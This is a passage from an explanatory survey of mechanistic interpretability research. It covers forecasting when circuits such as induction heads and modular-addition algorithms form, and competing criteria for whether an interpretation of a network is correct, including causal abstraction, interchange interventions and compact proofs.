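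In *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), Dong instead uses a measurement inside the network to predict when induction will appear. The prediction is based on how strongly the best previous-token head attends to the previous token before induction appears. Dong fitted the constants on five Pythia models, then predicted when induction would appear in six other models, with a median error of 5%. In a separate experiment, mixing passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text produced induction in all 10 runs above a certain concentration and in none of the 12 below it. Part of Dong's theory relies on an assumption about the randomness of training that no one has proved for transformers, but the measured predictions don't depend on it.

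### In-context learning can fade

A network may stop using an induction circuit after it forms. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning can disappear if training continues long enough and the task can be solved in more than one way. For example, if a picture has the same label in every sequence, a network can take the label from the context or store it in its weights. It may learn the first method early and later rely on the second.

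The clamping experiments don't explain this, because their labels changed in every sequence, leaving nothing to memorise. Singh and colleagues hope their subcircuit analysis and new tools will help explain it. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues followed, the in-context learning score stayed level to the end of training. Natural text always contains names and phrases that no model could have memorised, which may keep induction useful. But the same heads may not have been responsible for the score throughout. The loss on the 50th token kept falling, so the models may have needed additional mechanisms to maintain the gap between it and the loss on the 500th.

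## Can we predict which circuits training will build?

Researchers could forecast when induction heads would form partly because they already knew what the circuit looked like. To predict which circuit will form, they must choose among mechanisms that could all solve the same task. The most thoroughly studied example is addition modulo a fixed number. It wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1.

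### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network turns each number $a$ into the pair $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for a whole-number frequency $k$. This places the numbers on a circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

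$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, the number 10 is at 300°, or $(0.5, -0.87)$, and 3 is at 90°, or $(0, 1)$. The identities give $(0.87, 0.5)$, the point at 30°, so the answer is 1. This answer scores 1, and its neighbours, 12 and 2, each score 0.87. A second frequency widens the gap. With $k = 5$, each hour is a step of 150°, so the neighbours score $-0.87$. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number.

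The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

### The circuit behind grokking

These networks grok, meaning they generalise long after memorising their training examples, which were 30% of all pairs. Nanda and colleagues studied this delay by measuring how much each earlier snapshot of the network relied on the five frequencies the final network uses.

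For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses hardly changed, but removing those frequencies hurt performance on the training examples more and more, so the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with a trigonometric calculation. From pass 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly fell, well after the circuit had formed.

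This explains the jump after the fact, because the measurements depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

### Clocks, pizzas and the rest

Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The clock has to multiply one number's waves by the other's, which attention can do. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input, networks learned a different algorithm, which the paper calls the pizza.

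The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the disc that contains the average. The score for $c$ is roughly

$$\left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is small when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though their sums are different (8 and 10). Using several circles reduces the problem. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

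Zhong and colleagues then blended fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched sharply from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. So for these two algorithms, the architecture largely predicts which one a network learns.

But most of their networks used neither of the standard circular forms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly met the strict test for circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of these networks' algorithms for future work.

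Whether the clock and the pizza count as different circuits depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each frequency in the circuit narrows down the answer, and the frequencies together identify it.

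### How far does one task fix one circuit?

Universality, the third claim that Olah and colleagues made in 2020, is that different networks learn similar features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested this claim on networks that had to combine any two operations in a group. A group is a set of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects.

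Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks use representations. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each operation, so that combining operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by the sum of the diagonal entries of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$, which is highest for the correct answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the clock is a special case.

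Stander, Yu and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on the same kind of task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They think the networks sort rearrangements into cosets, such as the 24 rearrangements that send object 2 to place 4. If $b$ sends object 2 to place 4, and $a$ sends whatever is in place 4 to place 1, then $a$ after $b$ sends object 2 to place 1, and enough facts like this determine the answer.

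The two accounts are hard to tell apart because their mathematics overlaps. You can write a rearrangement of five objects as a 5-by-5 matrix of zeros and ones that shows where each object goes. Each entry records whether the rearrangement belongs to a certain coset, and multiplying two matrices combines this information. One of the two representations that Chughtai and colleagues found in their main network is this matrix with a redundant dimension removed. Evidence for the representation can therefore look like evidence for cosets, and vice versa.

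*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts missed much of the networks' structure, and combines them into a fuller one. It uses this account to prove guarantees about the accuracy of particular networks. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks, but many of those for which they failed did not fit the account, so the combined explanation isn't universal.

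Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which every network learns the same circuits, from weak universality, in which networks share a general principle but apply it in different ways. Their results support only the weak form. The networks consistently used representations, but they differed in which ones they learned, how many and in what order, depending on the random seed and training settings.

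Networks can also seem more different than they are if researchers choose the wrong coordinates. Multiplication modulo a prime looked messy because earlier analyses broke it down into the waves that suit addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer turns the multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by their logarithms, only a few frequencies appear, as with addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a very different kind of model, an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures.

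### Calculating the destination before training

All of these studies worked backwards from trained networks. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) instead use the group's multiplication table to calculate where a network will end up. Their argument uses the symmetry of the task. If you relabel the inputs by combining each with a fixed operation, the answers are relabelled to match and the task stays the same. A subspace of the embeddings that respects this symmetry must consist of complete representations. It must also distinguish all the operations from each other. For rearrangements of five objects, there are exactly two smallest subspaces that meet both requirements, each with 16 of the 120 available dimensions.

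Ordinary networks took a median of 64,050 steps to generalise, while networks confined to one of these subspaces took 150. Networks whose embeddings started in the subspace but were then trained freely took between 240 and 270 steps.

The team also started networks at various distances from the subspace and fitted a curve to the delays. Extended to ordinary random starting weights, the curve predicted a median delay of 63,158 steps, within 1.4% of the observed median. But individual runs took anywhere from 27,600 to 160,500 steps, so the curve predicts the median delay much better than the delay of any particular network.

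The theory doesn't predict which of the two smallest subspaces a run will use. For addition modulo 113, the same reasoning leaves many more options, since each of the 56 distinct frequencies can distinguish all the numbers. Doubling every number keeps every sum correct, as when $3 + 4 = 7$ becomes $6 + 8 = 14$, but changes each frequency into a different one. Multiplying by other constants can turn any frequency into any other. The task therefore gives no reason to prefer frequency 14, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from 56. Something else must determine which ones the network uses, such as the starting weights, the sample of training pairs or the way the numbers are encoded.

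### Competition between dormant neurons

Kunin and colleagues' theory of alternating gradient flows (2025) predicts the order in which a network learns features when the encoding does break the tie. It covers two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first nearly all the neurons are dormant, meaning that they contribute almost nothing to the output. Each one turns towards the feature that best matches the network's remaining error, as measured by

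$$U = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x) \cdot r(x)\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the neuron's output and $r(x)$ is the remaining error. The better the match, the faster the neuron grows. Eventually one neuron, or a group of them, becomes large enough to matter, and the active neurons adjust until they have reduced the error as far as they can. The remaining dormant neurons then compete to reduce what is left. The loss falls in steps, as it does when training moves between saddle points.

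In one version of modular addition, the network receives each number as a shifted copy of one fixed pattern. The theory predicts that the network learns the pattern's frequencies from strongest to weakest. If frequency 7 has strength 5, frequency 2 has strength 3 and frequency 4 has strength 1, the network should learn 7 first, then 2, then 4. In experiments, networks whose neurons square their inputs learned the frequencies in the predicted order.

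The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained received each number as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Such a list contains every frequency at equal strength, so we can't use this rule to predict that a network will use frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The rule helps only when some features are stronger in the data than others. That is presumably true of language, but we would have to know the competing features before we could rank them.

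### Common skills first

Michaud and colleagues proposed a simpler ranking in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a model's abilities consist of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the $k$-th most common skill is needed on a share of the data proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and lacking a skill costs the same whenever it is needed, then the avoidable loss after learning $n$ skills is about

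$$\sum_{k > n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

up to a constant. With $\alpha = 1$, a model that knows twice as many skills has half the avoidable loss. The model thereby explains how the total loss can fall smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly.

They tested it on artificial tasks that occurred with different frequencies. Networks learned each task abruptly, usually the common ones first, while the total loss followed a smooth power law. For language models, they grouped tokens whose predictions seemed to depend on the same skill, and the group sizes also roughly followed a power law. This is weaker evidence, because the groups depend on the clustering method.

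A skill's difficulty, as well as its frequency, affects when a network learns it. The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied uses two representations on every problem, so they are equally frequent. But it learned the simpler one, which records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd, around epoch 250, and the other around epoch 50,000. The quantisation model also predicts when a skill will appear but not which circuit will implement it, so a network that learned the clock algorithm and one that learned the pizza algorithm would count as having the same skill.

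### Waiting for the last part

Dong's theory of timing, which predicted when induction would appear, treats a circuit as something like an ice crystal that has to form by chance before it can grow. In physics this is called nucleation. Dong proposes that circuits form at the rate

$$J = N \,\nu\, \sigma(c)\, e^{-\beta K} - D.$$

Here $N$ is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as attention heads not yet used for something else, and $\nu$ is how often training attempts to form it. The drive $\sigma(c)$ depends on the share $c$ of relevant data, $K$ is the number of parts that must line up, and $D$ is the rate at which incomplete circuits break down. The exponential reflects the central assumption that a circuit missing even one part gives no benefit.

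If so, the time a circuit takes to form should depend on how many parts are missing, not on the circuit's size. Dong tested this with a task in which a network had to determine whether a certain set of bits contained an odd number of ones. Knowing only some of those bits gives no clue to the answer. With three parts missing, circuits of three, four and five parts took a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps to form. This fits the prediction, but the confidence interval for each median covers the whole range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of size.

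In language models, Dong removed one part at a time from circuits that had recently formed. The ability each circuit supported fell to a median of 17% of its former level, much lower than if each part contributed equally. But a finished circuit can depend on every part and still have formed through a series of small improvements, as the theories of induction heads describe. Dong thinks training rewards some parts separately, and only the last step needs all the parts to work together.

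The barrier is also much lower in language models. Each additional part multiplied the waiting time by only about 1.26 in Pythia, compared with at least 11 in the artificial task. The direct measurements cover only two to four parts, so an exponential fits them no better than a straight line.

One of Dong's experiments shows that a task's designer can mispredict the circuit. Networks had to output the sum of the previous $K$ tokens, which seemed to require a separate part of the circuit for each token. For $K = 3$, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6 continues with $2 + 3 + 6 = 11$. Doubling the last token and subtracting the one $K$ places before it gives the same answer, $2 \times 6 - 1 = 11$, and this shortcut needs only two tokens for any $K$. Networks learned the real sum for $K = 2$ and the shortcut for larger values. Dong withdrew the barrier measurements that relied on this task.

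Whether a circuit forms can also depend on the network's history, so the data and architecture alone are not always enough to predict it. After 3,600 steps of training on ordinary text, a small Pythia model no longer learned induction from a data mixture that produced it in a less trained model. Resetting the matrices that determine where heads attend restored the ability to learn induction in all six runs, while resetting those that determine what heads copy restored it in none.

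### Choosing data to build a circuit

Singular learning theory suggests turning the problem round and choosing the data so that a given structure forms. Free energy, the theory's combined measure of a solution's loss and complexity, depends on the training data, so changing the data can change which solution it favours. Wang and Murfet develop this idea in *Patterning* (2026). They measure how much some property of the network would respond to a small change in the mixture of data. For small changes, the responses add up:

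$$\Delta\mu \approx \chi\, \Delta h,$$

where $\Delta h$ lists the changes in the data, $\Delta\mu$ lists the resulting changes in the network, and $\chi$ is the matrix of measured responses. To get a desired $\Delta\mu$, you solve for $\Delta h$. Suppose one more unit of computer code strengthens circuit A by 2 and circuit B by 1, while one more unit of dialogue strengthens only B, by 1. Adding a unit of code and removing a unit of dialogue should then strengthen A and leave B unchanged.

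Wang and Murfet used this method to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model. In a bracket-matching task that several algorithms could solve perfectly on the training data, they could also influence which algorithm the network learned. But researchers have to know the target well enough to measure it, and the estimates rely on the kind of sampling that has proved difficult in large models.

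### What learning mechanics asks for

The learning-mechanics programme aims to derive results like these from the training process itself. Simon and colleagues want a theory that makes quantitative predictions, passes simple and repeatable experiments, and has stated limits. It can already predict one condition under which hidden layers will learn no new features. If the final layer's weights are scaled by one over the square root of the network's width, the hidden activations of a very wide network barely change during training, even though its outputs do. This is called the lazy regime. If the weights are instead scaled by one over the width, the network is in the rich regime, where the hidden layers do change, and it makes sense to search for newly learned circuits only in this regime.

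Under this programme, interpretability researchers would supply well-measured phenomena with a clear connection to the data, such as modular addition and induction heads, which have both already prompted a good deal of mathematical work. Theorists would in turn work out when interpretability's assumptions hold, including the assumptions that a circuit occupies only a few components and that complex computations consist of simpler, reusable ones. Simon and colleagues compare the theory's role to that of evolution in biology, which explains how the structures that anatomists describe came about.

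Training seems to favour simple functions, but nobody has found a general measure of simplicity that it minimises. With such a measure, researchers could list the circuits that solve a task and predict that training will find the simplest. The measure would have to take the architecture into account, since the clock algorithm is easy to implement with attention and hard without it.

Simon and colleagues mostly expect their theory to predict broad statistics, and say it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. It might therefore predict how many features a layer learns, or how quickly, without identifying any of them.

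### Predictions about real language models

The closest anyone has come to predicting a circuit in a language model is forecasting when induction will appear. Dong found that induction takes about 1.24 times as many steps to form as the previous-token head, which gives little warning: if that head forms at step 1,000, induction should follow at about step 1,240. A forecast made earlier in training, from a single measurement at step 512, had a median error of 12.8%. In both cases Dong already knew which head to watch, because other researchers had found it by studying trained models. Dong also predicted the timing for three new combinations of conditions. The errors were 1.3% and 8.4% for two of them, and 112% for the third, which was close to the minimum share of relevant data.

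Extrapolating from small networks can predict the wrong circuit. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B counts months using ordinary addition, even though language models represent both months and numbers as loops, as Goodfire notes. Studying modular addition would have helped someone predict the loop of months, but might well have led them to expect the model to count by rotating around it. A language model can reuse the ordinary addition it has learned from a huge amount of text, which a network trained only on modular addition has not learned.

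This suggests why Jeong and colleagues' success will be hard to repeat for language. They could list every candidate because a group has a complete multiplication table and a finite set of representations. Text has no such table, and a model can reuse circuits it has already built for other tasks when it learns a new one. It may be more realistic to predict a short list of possible circuits and the conditions that favour each, which is roughly what researchers can now do for the clock and the pizza. Researchers could test such predictions fairly on publicly released training snapshots by publishing a list for an ability whose circuit nobody has examined, and only then looking inside the model.

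## What makes an interpretation of a network correct?

The matrix and coset accounts of the group-operation networks describe different algorithms, but both algorithms give the same correct answers as the networks, so outputs alone can't show which account is correct. Researchers first have to define what it means for a network to carry out one algorithm rather than another.

### Three levels of description

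In 1982 David Marr, who studied vision, described three levels at which we can understand a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. For example, it might find the largest of four numbers. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents the quantities and what steps it takes, such as comparing the numbers in pairs or sorting them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

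In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply these levels to neural networks. We already know the implementation, because anyone with the weights can list every multiplication. The main thing we lack is the algorithm. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. A table of sums and a method for carrying digits could both be behaviourally faithful to a network that adds, but at most one describes how the network adds.

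An algorithm's intermediate result might be "the partial sum is 9", while the network's is a list of several thousand numbers. To check whether they match, we need a way to translate between them.

### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the translation as a map $\tau$ from states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables. A second map, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

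$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. Here $N_i$ is the network's state after the intervention and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm's state after the matching one. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. The map may simplify by ignoring some neurons, grouping others into one variable, and treating different activations as the same value.

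Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the test with a network that adds three digits. Suppose a researcher thinks the network computes $(a + b) + c$ and stores $a + b$ in a group of neurons $L$. The researcher runs the network on a base input, $(1, 2, 3)$, and on a source input, $(4, 5, 6)$, then runs the base input again with the activation at $L$ replaced by the one from the source. This replacement is called an interchange intervention. In the algorithm, the same swap changes the partial sum from 3 to 9, so the network should output $9 + 3 = 12$ if the researcher is right.

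An output of 12 doesn't show that $L$ holds $a + b$, however. With these inputs, any location that holds the sum of two of the digits gives 12. A different source input separates the possibilities:

| What the network reads from $L$ | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (7, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 15 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 10 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 13 |
| $a$ only | 9 | 12 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 16 |
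| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

The definition therefore requires the outputs to match for every pair of inputs, which for three digits means a million ordered pairs. Researchers usually test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) sets up a comparison of this kind for GPT-2 small. It includes one hypothesis for each pair of numbers the model might add first, one in which the model has added nothing yet, and one in which it has added all three.

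This test is stricter than a probe because, as the last row of the table shows, the swap leaves the output at 6 if the network doesn't use what a probe reads from $L$. It is also stricter than checking the network's answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is right on all four of its possible inputs but fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps for a two-variable algorithm, an accuracy of 81.25%.

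A variable is often spread across the layer, so no group of neurons corresponds neatly to it. Distributed alignment search therefore rotates the activation and swaps only some of the rotated coordinates. It uses gradient descent to find the rotation that gives the highest accuracy. Feucht and colleagues describe a version that learns a small set of orthogonal directions. Because the rotation is a linear map, the search can succeed only if the variable occupies a linear subspace.

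### When the map does the computing

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without linearity or a similar restriction, a network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it, under certain conditions. Mainly, every layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart and, for each possible output, have some activation that would produce it. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to line up with the algorithm's steps.

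Suppose the adding network computes $a + (b + c)$. An unrestricted map can recover all three digits from the activation at $L$, compute $a + b$, and output the result as the value of a variable. After a swap, it can convert the new value back into whichever activation makes the later layers output the number that the algorithm predicts. Because the map does the computation, the network passes every test for an algorithm that it doesn't use.

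The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on several networks. In one task, a language model had to complete a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the answer is "Juana". The algorithm under test had one variable, the order in which the names appeared. The maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the largest model, with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

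However, on a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors for equality, the maps stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores its first input unchanged. The researchers suspect that the maps were too small. On the name task, a map trained with one set of names did badly on sentences with new names, so it had probably memorised much of what it needed.

If researchers allow only linear maps, they will miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, such as the tokens in an onion representation, but if they allow very flexible maps, a perfect score is no longer evidence that an interpretation is correct. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the maps should be. Researchers had the same problem with probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself, and they never fully solved it.

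### 45,543 readings of one small network

Correct interpretations can also conflict when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neurons feeding it. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

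One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of its two binary inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if you count both 1 and 2 as "true", and AND if you count only 2. Later neurons rule out some of these choices, but evidently not enough to leave a single interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. You can compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They listed 56 such formulas and tested two algorithms by hand on this network. Both passed every interchange intervention, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

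Larger networks had more interpretations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

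Some of these results are compatible. A network can contain several parts that can each do a task alone, like some of the induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied. "This part can compute XOR" may therefore be true of many parts. But the different interpretations of a single circuit do conflict, since a neuron that represents OR in one may represent AND in another.

### Choosing a simpler map

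The most common fix is to allow only linear maps, which deals fairly well with the problem that Sutter and colleagues found. In their experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the language model's own ability, as you would expect if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have done part of the task. It would also be useful to require that maps work on inputs that differ from those used to fit them, such as new names. This requirement doesn't assume that features are linear.

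Neither restriction would remove the many interpretations of the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues assigned variables directly to groups of neurons, without rotations. Allowing rotations could only add matches. They suggest a stricter requirement, that an interpretation account for the whole network and that causal evidence support leaving any part out. This should rule out some circuits that work only in isolation, but it's unclear how many interpretations would remain.

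### Counting the bits

Another approach is to choose the interpretation that takes the fewest bits to state, among those that meet two conditions. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) describes a network as a wiring diagram together with the function that each box computes. You could label a box by its place in the diagram or by observing its function, and the first condition is that the two labels agree. The second is that someone must be able to rebuild every box from the interpretation, up to a chosen error.

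In their example, a linear classifier uses 64 input features to identify an animal and its colour. They count 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 bits for each weight.

| Description | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts share a box | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Colour part separated from it | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last description is the shortest and also the most informative, because it shows that the network identifies colour separately from the animal.

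This approach penalises the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained, since a description that relies on an eight-layer map has to include the bits needed to specify that map. It also gives a reason to prefer some readings of the XOR network to others. However, the ranking depends on how many bits each part is assigned. If each box or wire took 80 bits instead of 16, the undivided box would have the shortest description of the three. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that their bit values are crude. They also separate what it takes to describe the parts from what it takes to relate them to ideas that people understand, and the latter depends on the reader.

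Ranking interpretations by length doesn't show that the shortest one is true, either. Méloux and colleagues question why we should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one candidate.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying it. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva produce variants of each network they compare by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then check how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into another's. If a network resembles the other network's variants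 as closely as its own, the pair gets a score near 1.

They tested the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They designed six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and looking for duplicates, so different algorithms scored higher when they were more alike.

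Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit to complete a sentence with the right name and Pythia models use another. The scores matched this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one with the same interpretation.

Both original difficulties remain. The comparison uses linear transformations, so it makes much the same assumption about encoding as a linear map does. To make variants of a language model, Sun and Toneva also need to know which parts lie outside the circuit. In a network with 85 perfect circuits, a part outside one circuit may belong to another, so the choice of circuit could affect the score. If an interpretation of the small model is wrong, showing that the large model is equivalent only extends the mistake to the large model.

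### How short a proof, how tight a bound

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an interpretation by whether it helps prove something about the network. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model uses a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 40 and 39, the head puts roughly three-quarters of its attention on 40.

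Running such a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is and requires no understanding of how it works. A researcher who does understand it can check far fewer cases, but has to assume the worst case for every part the interpretation leaves out.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the model's workings | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
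| Cubic | The model's division into three separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | How the head attends and copies | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

Brute force takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof, but guarantees less than five percentage points more accuracy. The cubic proof works because if a model like this is correct on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on more varied ones. One step of the sub-cubic proof shows more directly how understanding helps. It uses the fact that some components hardly vary with one of their inputs. Without that step, the proof takes about the same amount of computation but guarantees only 34.9% accuracy. For some of the shorter proofs, the guarantee was also tighter in models that fitted the interpretation more closely.

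Compact proofs are a good answer to the problem of overly flexible maps. The proof is about the actual weights, so a wrong interpretation can lead to a weak guarantee or a long proof, but not to a false guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. Researchers applied the same kind of test to the combined account of the group-operation networks.

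However, compact proofs don't select a unique interpretation. Two different interpretations could lead to equally short and tight proofs, and there is no fixed rule for trading length against tightness. For the XOR network, you can check all four inputs directly, so none of the 45,543 interpretations could shorten the proof by much. The method also scores an interpretation by what it implies about the network's accuracy, and a researcher may care about something else.

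Small unexplained errors are a more serious obstacle. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. A larger model has many more places for such errors to build up.

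### Is one correct answer necessary?

Perhaps researchers don't need a unique interpretation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network for a stated purpose. Physicists similarly use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian form of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to change how a model completes names might need a different partial account from a scientist who wants to know how the model learned to complete them.

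Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that swapping part of an activation can switch on a pathway that is normally dormant, so that the intervention works but misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues' reply included the pragmatic argument that the resulting explanation still let people predict and manipulate the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not accept this as a complete defence, because they think that a network's own computation is itself an explanation of its behaviour and that interpretability should try to recover it.

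The pragmatic view is hardest to defend when the goal is safety, because an explanation that has been useful so far doesn't guarantee how a model will behave on new inputs. Two interpretations can agree on every input researchers have tried and disagree on one they haven't, and a safety guarantee has to cover untried inputs too. Gross and colleagues argue that for formal proofs to help make powerful AI systems safe, they must cover a specific model's behaviour over its whole range of inputs.

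A guarantee doesn't require a unique interpretation. If ten incompatible accounts each led to a valid proof that a model never does something dangerous, it wouldn't matter which was the "real" one. But at least one account must be accurate enough that the proof relies little on worst-case assumptions. So far, researchers have managed this only for very small networks. Even in the max-of-four models, which were 99.92% accurate, a proof based on the detailed account of how the head attends and copies could guarantee an accuracy of only about 70%.

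## Must an interpretation exist, and can it be found?

A list of a network's weights describes the network exactly but doesn't explain how it works, so researchers who look for an interpretation assume that a shorter or better organised account exists. Even if it does, people might be unable to understand it, or finding it might take more computation than anyone has.

A short account can also be useless. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a short program describes it completely. But running that program would just repeat the training and produce the same unexplained weights.

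### Explanatory optimism

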